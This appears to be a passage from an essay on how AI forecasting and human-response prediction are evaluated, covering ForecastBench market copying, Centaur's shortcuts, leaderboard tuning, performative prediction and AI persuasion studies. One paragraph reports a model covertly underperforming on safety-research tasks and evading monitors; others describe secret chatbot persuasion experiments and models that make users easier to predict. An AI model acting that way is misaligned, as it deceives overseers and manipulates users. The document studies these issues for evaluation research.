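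Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters nine days and, about halfway through, let them see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. But each question had only eight forecasters on average. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says Good Judgment uses at least 16 for its own clients, and that they update their forecasts as news arrives. A larger team with more time might well have scored better.

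Developers have also had time to prepare, since they now know which data sources the dataset questions use, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. Some market questions are much like dataset questions. Good Judgment cites one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate records can settle.

The difficulty adjustment can also bias the comparison between superforecasters and newer systems. On market questions, the institute compares the superforecasters with market prices from 2024, but newer systems with more recent prices. If markets have since become more accurate, perhaps because traders use AI, it's harder to beat them by the same margin now. The adjustment would then underrate the newer systems, whereas it would overrate them if markets have become less accurate.

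Metaculus's results are the best evidence against the objection about old forecasts. Its Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same season, with three days for each question and the chance to discuss it, yet the bots nearly closed the gap. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in every quarterly competition to support its doubts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results less than six weeks later. However, these questions resolve within months, so the results are little evidence about longer forecasts, and they don't show how bots would do against a large team of Good Judgment's own forecasters.

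Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters correctly gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. But one decision is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster at 100 percent gets a Brier score of 0, and one at 92 percent gets 0.0064. If the cut had not come, the scores would have been 1 and 0.85, a much larger gap in the market's favor.

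### How copying the market earns a good score

ForecastBench's tournament prompts include the market price from the day the institute assembled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying market prices works because prices combine the knowledge of many people. Suppose a market gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance, and 80 of them happen. One forecaster copies the price. Another ignores it and gives every event a 65 percent chance. A third starts from the price and uses news to sort the events correctly into 50 with a 90 percent chance and 50 with a 70 percent chance.

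| Forecaster | Brier score | After subtracting the market's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 0.16 | 0 |
| Says 65 percent each time | 0.1825 | +0.0225 |
| Improves on the price | 0.15 | −0.01 |

The copier looks skilled if judged by the Brier score alone. It easily beats someone who always says 50 percent, which scores 0.25, and it is almost as good as the forecaster who found useful news. Subtracting the market's score leaves 0, because the copier added nothing to the market's forecasts. The subtraction also keeps a copier from gaining by answering easy questions. If the market had been 95 percent sure of every event and equally well calibrated, the copier's Brier score would have been 0.0475, but its difference from the market's score would still have been 0.

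ForecastBench makes this subtraction but then adds back the market's average Brier score before converting the result to an index, so the leaderboard doesn't show what score a model would get by copying the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, calculates that score. On August 11, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769, so copying the price on the due date would give an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. Copying the price in the prompt, which is ten days older and slightly less accurate, would give 70.93.

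| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, median | 75.6 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |
| Always 50 percent | 50 |

Without the market price, baseline models with no search tools did little better than always answering 50 percent. Giving them the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better by copying it unchanged. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that a market price of 36 percent seemed "about right".

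Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price entrants were shown, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown. An entry could therefore lose just by copying the older price. In a fairer comparison for copying, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, or 75 percent, scored no higher than 70.93.

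Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a clear lead over the market. Without the correction for multiple tests, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it's fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose before seeing any of their forecasts for the study. But the institute drew attention to Cassi's system because it ranked so high, largely on the same kind of data, so it could have been singled out partly by luck. Its lead over the superforecasters is also uncertain, because their scores relative to the market differ by only 0.005 and the superforecasters' score comes from just 57 resolved market questions.

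Adding back the market's average also makes the index unstable, so forecasters can appear to get worse when they haven't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed and their Brier score remained 0.0173 better than the market's. The index fell because the newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the market's average by 37 percent.

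Dominus objects mainly to how other people quote the scores, and does not accuse the institute of hiding anything. Karger and colleagues had already reported that the best models in 2024 all had access to the market price, and the institute publishes results for models without it. A system that starts from a good price may satisfy someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but an evaluator measuring the system's own ability needs to know what it added.

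A forecaster who independently reaches the same number as the market gets the same score as one who copies it, so subtraction can't show where a forecast came from. To distinguish the two, evaluators have to prevent access to the human forecasts. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots for this reason, though a bot with web search might still find market prices for similar questions elsewhere.

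### Questions without an answer key

The parity results come from questions whose answers eventually become known. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen under a policy that may never be adopted, or whether one event causes another. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election victory for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Newer models may be better, and the institute is preparing another test.

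Causal questions are harder to score because only one version of history happens. If the economy does badly after the Democrats win an election, their policies may be responsible, or a bad economy may have helped them win and then continued. To get an answer key, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing, play it forward many times, and compare the outcomes with a model's forecasts. Randomized experiments provide a similar answer key for predictions of human responses.

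### What changes when people supply the key

In a human-response task, researchers score a model's predictions against people's actual responses and may also compare them with experts' predictions. For example, a survey could measure how many adults support a new tax, while experts and a model each predict the result. If the model becomes more accurate than the experts, the survey can still show how far off its predictions are.

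Old human data is a bigger problem in a test of predicting human responses than in ForecastBench. The 2024 superforecasters' forecasts may be a poor comparison for a 2026 system, but their age doesn't affect whether an event happened. An old survey can be wrong about what people think now, because opinions and survey populations change. Evaluators therefore need new respondents as well as new human forecasters. Ideally, the forecasters would answer the same questions as the model at the same time, as Metaculus's Pros do. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so even a new group may not show what people can do without it.

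Evaluators should also publish the score that a model could get by copying. For a survey, the obvious thing to copy is an earlier poll. Suppose that 62 percent of adults supported a tax last year and 58 percent support it this year. A forecast of 61 percent misses by 3 points, and copying last year's result misses by 4. With 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone averages about 1.2 points, so a 1-point lead on a single question is weak evidence that the model predicts better than copying. Evaluators could average the difference between the two errors over many questions. For a new question, they could copy the result of the most similar earlier one. They should report the difference without adding anything back, so that in every year a score of zero means the model did only as well as copying.

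Separating the answers used to score forecasts from the standard of comparison matters most when those answers are slow or expensive to obtain. ForecastBench originally used market prices for both. Until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts by their squared distance from the previous day's price, reasoning that prices tend to move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. They replaced these provisional scores once the outcome was known.

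While forecasts are scored against the market's estimate, a forecaster who knew more than the market could lose points for it. If an event has a 90 percent chance and the market's estimate is 70 percent, a forecast of 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.04, while a forecast that copies the market gets no penalty. Similarly, if evaluators saved money by scoring models against experts' predictions of a survey instead of running the survey, a model that predicted the responses more accurately than the experts did would score worse than one that copied the experts.

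## Can a model score well without understanding people?

A model can predict people's responses well without understanding them, much as a forecaster can do about as well as a prediction market by copying its price. The model may have seen the answers during training or may rely on a regularity that has little to do with the question, or its developer may have tuned it to one group of respondents. This needn't worry someone who only wants a forecast for a familiar kind of question. It matters when evaluators take the score as evidence that the model understands people, in the practical sense that it can predict how they will respond to something new. Low scores can also mislead, because a model sometimes performs below its ability.

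### Remembering published answers

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Human-response tasks are especially prone to it because pollsters publish their results and textbooks describe classic experiments. The personality questionnaire in BehaviorBench comes from a publicly available dataset of about a million responses (Huang et al.). A model is unlikely to have memorized one respondent's 50 answers, but it could have learned how people in general answer each question.

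Memorized items can make a model's average score much better. Suppose a model has memorized the results of 40 out of 100 survey questions and has never seen the other 60. If its total variation distance is 0.02 on the memorized questions and 0.15 on the rest, its average is 0.098, about a third lower than on the unseen questions alone.

One check for memorization is to test the model on studies whose results came out after its training data ends, as Vivalt did with economics experiments. But accuracy could drop on these studies just because they are harder to predict. An older model can serve as a control if its training ended before any of the results came out. For example, the tested model might have an average distance of 0.06 on earlier questions and 0.12 on later ones, while the older model has 0.14 and 0.15. The later questions then seem only about 0.01 harder, so memorization probably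 explains most of the tested model's better score on the earlier ones. Evaluators also have to turn off web search and ask whether the developer trained the model on any text newer than the stated cutoff.

Another check is to alter the items. Evaluators then have to ask people again, because they can't calculate the new answer as they could for an altered arithmetic problem. Suppose 80 percent of people would flip the switch in the published version of the switch dilemma, but only 55 percent would when the two people on the side track are children. A model that forecasts 80 percent for both versions has either recalled the old result or missed the importance of the change. In either case, its good score on the published version was misleading.

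Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour*, reports a more basic objection from a talk by Dokyun Lee. A model that recalls known results, or fills in the gaps between them, has not shown that it can predict responses to situations unlike any in its data. Truly new situations have no existing data to validate the model with, but researchers can collect some after the model has made its prediction.

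### What Centaur's creators claimed

The most disputed case of a possible shortcut is Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers transcribed 160 experiments into text to create Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. A transcript typically contains the instructions and then, for each trial, what the participant saw and chose and what feedback followed. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, adjusting only added parameters equal in number to 0.15 percent of the original model's.

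Centaur was tested on the 10 percent of participants kept out of its training data. Its average log score was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models, which psychologists design for particular kinds of experiment. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 percent for the participant's actual choice. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

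Those participants were new to Centaur, but the experiments were not. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested it on experiments that differed from the ones in Psych-101:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure: three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

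The first two results are good evidence that Centaur can handle modest changes to an experiment. The third is weaker than it looks. The reasoning problems were based on the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally have five options. If these problems also had five, assigning 20 percent to each option would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

The *Nature* paper says that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that researchers can express in natural language, and presents the model as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), an earlier version of the paper went further and called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition.

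### Tests that take away the task

If Centaur predicts choices by understanding what people are supposed to do in a task, its predictions should get much worse without information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu report that Centaur still beat cognitive models in some experiments when they withheld this information. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. In other experiments, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models when the researchers removed the person's earlier choices.

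In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the trials. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. In a third, they deleted everything except the participant's earlier choices.

Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in every version but were often still better than the cognitive models'. When given no instructions, or the order to output J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When given only earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

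The results from the first two versions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The trial record still contains most of the task. In one experiment, it describes each tree the participant could plant, the decision and the points that followed, so a reader could work out the aim without instructions. It is also unclear whether a good predictor should follow the order to output J. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and in the record the participant presses other keys. A person who read the order and then saw participants ignore it for 50 trials would also expect them to continue.

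The version with only earlier choices is more damaging, because on those two tasks Centaur could beat the cognitive models without any information about what people were choosing between. Using past choices is legitimate, since people do tend to repeat themselves, but a high score on those tasks is poor evidence that Centaur takes the task into account. This could affect much of Psych-101, because Ziems and colleagues classify 44 percent of its experiments as reward-maximization tasks, in which people typically choose repeatedly among the same options.

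Centaur's creators do not appear to have published a direct reply, and they did not respond to questions for Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the critics had tested only four tasks but had done enough to shift the burden of proof. The closest thing to a reply comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101, and found that fine-tuning had improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Centaur evidently learned something that carries over to other experiments, but this does not rule out a shortcut, because a tendency to expect repeated choices would also carry over.

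### Which information the models use

A broader test supports part of the criticism and contradicts another part. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. With eight of them, they removed more and more of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

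R = (ln k − error with the reduced text) / (ln k − error with the full text)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the log score of a forecast that gives every option the same probability. R is 1 if the model's loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Text given to the model | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Transcript without instructions | 0.84 |
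| List of possible actions, earlier choices, and vague phrases such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| List of possible actions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, in line with Liu and Ding's results. But the models depended heavily on what participants saw and what feedback they received, and on average participants' earlier choices alone were far from enough to predict their responses well. Xie and Zhu's result does hold for the two sequential tasks they examined, both of which are among the 27 tasks.

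A model that only lacked information could score 0 by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below 0, probably because the reduced transcripts looked so unlike the ones they were trained on. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from the strange format rather than from the missing information.

For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times. Shuffling barely changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because the order of those trials carries no information. Shuffling did change the predictions in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer. A model that only continued a sequence of key presses would be unlikely to show this difference.

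All fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without such training when predicting new participants in the same experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201. Size mattered little within Psych-101, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur, but larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar experiments. Predicting people in a familiar experiment apparently doesn't require the broad knowledge of a large model. Evaluators who want to know whether a model understands people should therefore hold out whole experiments, not just participants.

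Evaluators should also check whether the model uses what it knows about the person. Binz and colleagues (2026) added participants' age, gender, nationality and education to the transcripts, and diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This changed the accuracy of individual predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations for the models they tested. The benefit was no larger in studies of development, where age is known to matter. A participant's earlier choices may already reveal much of this information, which could explain the small effect. Even so, a good score in such experiments is little evidence that a model knows how older and younger people differ.

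### Predicting the next choice and acting like a person

A model that accurately predicts each of a participant's choices may still be unable to simulate that participant. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds switch. If a player picks machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the switch and picks machine 2 for the next 45, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the rule played the game itself, it would never change machines.

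Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of repeated choices between two slot machines, feeding its own choices back to it. The better machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds reversed after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted to the reversal less than the original Llama did, and in some runs it stuck with one machine throughout. Yet Centaur had predicted each next choice better than Llama had, at least on data from a standard learning model, not from people.

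Centaur showed a similar weakness in a card-sorting test that was not part of its training. Players have to discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

The evidence on a third task is mixed. Binz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Centaur earned about as much as people did in the "horizon task", another slot-machine game, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect the task is designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more rounds left to benefit from what they learn. Both results could be right, because the teams used different measures and a model can match people's average reward while responding differently to the number of rounds.

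Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur also differs from people in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The *Nature* paper reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted people's response times better than Llama's did. That is a useful prediction, but it doesn't mean that Centaur's own reaction times would resemble a person's.

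### Tuning to one pool of raters

Developers can also raise a score by tuning a model to the preferences of the particular people who judge it. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place. Meta had entered an experimental version optimized for conversation, not the version it released to the public. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd.

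*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena allowed some developers to do this and publish only the scores they liked. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, luck would put the best score about two standard errors above the average. With a standard error of 8 points, for example, the developer would gain about 16 points without improving the model. The paper also showed that training on LMArena data could more than double a model's win rate on a test built from similar questions.

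LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customized model, and updated its policies. Its default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended testing before release as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. The policy and ranking changes make some tricks harder, but a developer can still gain by learning what LMArena's voters like.

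If evaluators always recruit respondents from the same place, a model can score well by being tuned to those respondents. A model tuned to workers on Mechanical Turk, for example, could do well for years without getting any better at predicting the general population. Chatbot Arena has the same weakness, though its votes measure whether people like a model's answers rather than whether it can predict people. Evaluators can detect such tuning in a prediction test by putting the same questions to a second sample recruited differently. If the model's error is close to the noise ceiling in the usual sample and far from it in the other, its developer has probably fitted it to the usual sample. Evaluators should also test the version available to the public and publish the results of every variant a developer enters.

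### When a low score hides ability

A low score may not mean that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16 percent when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

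A model could also underperform when forecasting human responses, for instance if it has learned to avoid helping with political manipulation and is asked which messages sway voters. Comparing the forecasts with people's answers would show that they were bad, but not why. Evaluators can ask for the same forecasts several times with different stated purposes. If the error rises sharply when the stated purpose is to help a political campaign, the better score is closer to the model's real ability. If the scores don't differ, the model may still be underperforming for every stated purpose.

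Ordinary training can also reduce accuracy. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models predicted people's choices worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. For models trained to reason, the average gap was 0.14. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. This is another reason to test base models alongside their tuned versions.

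### Collecting the answers after the predictions

In most tests, an answer key already exists when the model takes the test. The answer key may have leaked into the training data, or an AI agent with internet access may find it. In a human-response task, evaluators can question the model before they question people, so no answer key exists when the model makes its predictions. Forecasts of world events share this advantage, but evaluators can run a survey whenever they choose and on almost any subject.

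The procedure has four steps:

1. Evaluators write new items. They also decide who the reference population is, how many people they will ask and how they will score the forecasts.
2. They record the model's predictions and lock them, along with the model version and the prompt. To prove later that nobody has changed the file, they can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents. Changing one digit in the file would produce a different code, but the code doesn't reveal the predictions.
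3. They draw a random sample from the reference population and collect the answers, without showing anyone the predictions.
4. They score every prediction and publish the result alongside the noise ceiling and the score a model could get by copying the most similar earlier survey.

Collecting 1,000 answers to each of 100 yes-or-no questions would take 5,000 respondents if each person answered 20. With that many answers per question, sampling error is small enough to distinguish a model that is typically off by 3 percentage points from one that is off by 6.

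Locking the predictions before anyone takes part also prevents the model from using participants' earlier choices, which helped Centaur. For a new slot-machine experiment, the model would have to forecast a pattern, such as the share of players who switch machines within ten rounds of the odds changing. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur reproduced this kind of pattern poorly. To test predictions of each next choice, evaluators can instead lock the model and its settings, then record every prediction before the participant chooses.

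If a model's predictions are recorded before people respond, it can't have seen their answers, but it may still draw on dozens of similar old polls. Evaluators could report separate scores for reworded questions, new questions on familiar topics, and situations that people have rarely or never faced. If reworded questions are the only group where the model predicts better than a copy of an earlier survey's results, it has shown little ability to predict responses to anything new.

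Locking doesn't expose shortcuts either. A model might score well by assuming that most people agree with any statement they read, so evaluators should include statements with opposite meanings and compare the model with simple rules like this one. Locking also doesn't reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming, or correct for a sample that doesn't represent the reference population.

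Evaluators can also use the items for only one round, because once the answers are published, later models can learn them and developers can study the style of the questions. Each round therefore needs new questions and answers, which makes the method more expensive than reusing a fixed test. Evaluators must also keep the predictions from respondents until the survey is over, because people who see them may answer differently.

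## What if the model changes the answers it predicts?

If a newspaper predicts that a measure will win easily, some undecided people may decide to support it. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it judges them to be risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the applicant defaults, the bank's prediction looks accurate partly because the bank acted on it.

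If a model influences people's answers in a human-response task, those answers are still the correct ones, but they are no longer independent of the model. Evaluators can prevent this in a single test by keeping the predictions secret until people have answered. That doesn't help with forecasts that the public reads routinely, or with a model that influences its users in other ways.

### A forecast that makes itself true

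Suppose 55 percent of adults would support a measure if nobody published a forecast. Once people see a forecast f, support becomes 0.35 + 0.4f, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 percentage points of support.

| Published forecast | Support afterwards | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 55% | 57% | 2 |
| 58.3% | 58.3% | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 10 |

If a forecaster correctly reports the original support, 55 percent, the forecast is off by 2 points after publication. A forecast of 58.3 percent overstates the original support by 3.3 points but gets a perfect score, because publishing it raises support to 58.3 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable, meaning that it is right once its own effect is included. We find it by solving f = 0.35 + 0.4f, which gives f = 0.35/0.6, or about 0.583.

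A forecaster can reach this number without knowing the formula. If it publishes 55 percent, gets a result of 57, publishes 57, gets 57.8, and so on, its forecasts approach 58.3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if people don't react too strongly to the forecasts and the error measure meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all, once the model's influence on the results is taken into account.

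Some of the most useful predictions prevent what they predict. For example, a driver who hears a collision warning brakes and avoids the collision. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want such predictions when we ask an AI system to identify future risks. An evaluator who scored these warnings against what happened afterwards would penalize the ones that prevented harm.

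### When predictable people improve the score

A forecaster that publishes 58.3 percent has accounted for its own influence to make its forecast accurate. A forecaster has a different incentive if its score improves when people become easier to predict.

This can happen in the same example if evaluators compare the forecast with each person's answer instead of with the overall percentage. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, its expected Brier score is 0.35 − 0.3p + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0.75. Publishing that forecast raises support to 65 percent and scores 0.2375, compared with 0.2431 for the stable forecast of 58.3 percent. The 75 percent forecast is 10 points too high, but it scores better because individual answers are easier to predict when 65 percent of people agree than when 58.3 percent do. Scoring against the overall percentage removes this reward because only the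 stable forecast has no error.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but such rules guarantee honesty only if forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is usually not stable, meaning that it differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it. For yes-or-no questions, some proper rules make this gap as small as desired, but the penalty for a given error then varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can remove the gap in general.

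There can also be several stable forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct once readers had reacted to them. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a system that chose forecasts only by expected score would rank 10 and 90 percent equally.

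*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that influence people over time. A news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what its readers like, but also by changing their interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

In their simplest experiment, which involves no people, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and so becomes easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way, on their current error, almost never took advantage of this. Many did when the researchers trained a large number of models side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favored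 models that had made their later numbers easier to predict, even though the measure of success was the same.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated news service. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Moving models between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple experiment but didn't work well in the news simulation.

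Krueger and colleagues built the drift in interests into their simulated readers, so the results are not evidence of how easily real readers change. They do suggest that a developer could create this incentive by accident, for example by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a chatbot best predicts its own users. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores a similar worry about a machine built only to predict accurately.

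### How far models can move opinion

Models can change people's political opinions considerably in a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

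Models are now better than skilled people at persuading others, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

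In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a conversation they might not have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

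| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject. This only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the chatbot's arguments because of the instructions, attitudes changed by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

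Biased writing assistants have had larger effects. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

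*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who didn't. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

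*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the AI's, so even a suggestion they reject may direct their thinking.

Half a point is close to the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The hidden persuasion moved people by only 0.05 points. The comparison is rough because the issues differ. Everyone in the writing experiments also had to write about the issue with the biased text in front of them. In everyday use, most writing has nothing to do with the death penalty, so the average effect on such opinions is likely to be much smaller.

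Specific warnings may help. A general disclaimer about AI errors did not protect people in the writing study. But in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favored the opposing party.

### Does predicting people help to persuade them?

A model that can predict how someone will react to several arguments could choose the one that works best. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. Another model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

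This raised persuasion by 2.3 points with open-weight Llama models. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an unmodified GPT-4o. The average gain with leading commercial models was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that those models draft more similar replies, which leaves less to choose from.

The more the drafts' effects vary, the more a predictor gains by choosing among them. Suppose the true effects of 12 drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point. A perfect predictor gains about 1.6 points on average by choosing the best draft instead of a random one. One whose predictions correlate at 0.4 with the true effects gains about 0.65 points. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, both gains are halved.

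Information about the individual made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points. The number of checkable claims per conversation mattered more, explaining 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Choosing replies by predicted effect also increased the number of claims in the Llama models' conversations, so the predictor may have learned mainly that people respond to more information.

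The contest with debaters also suggests that the models' advantage comes from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

Skill at predicting people therefore helps with persuasion, but so far it has helped less than having plenty of arguments. Larger models tend to be better at both predicting and persuading, perhaps because they know more. To separate the effect of predictive skill from that of knowledge, researchers could have several models forecast how people will react to a set of messages, then have the same models try to persuade other people. If the better forecasters were more persuasive among models with similar general knowledge and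 writing speed, a high score on human-response tasks would also be a warning sign about a model's ability to persuade.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

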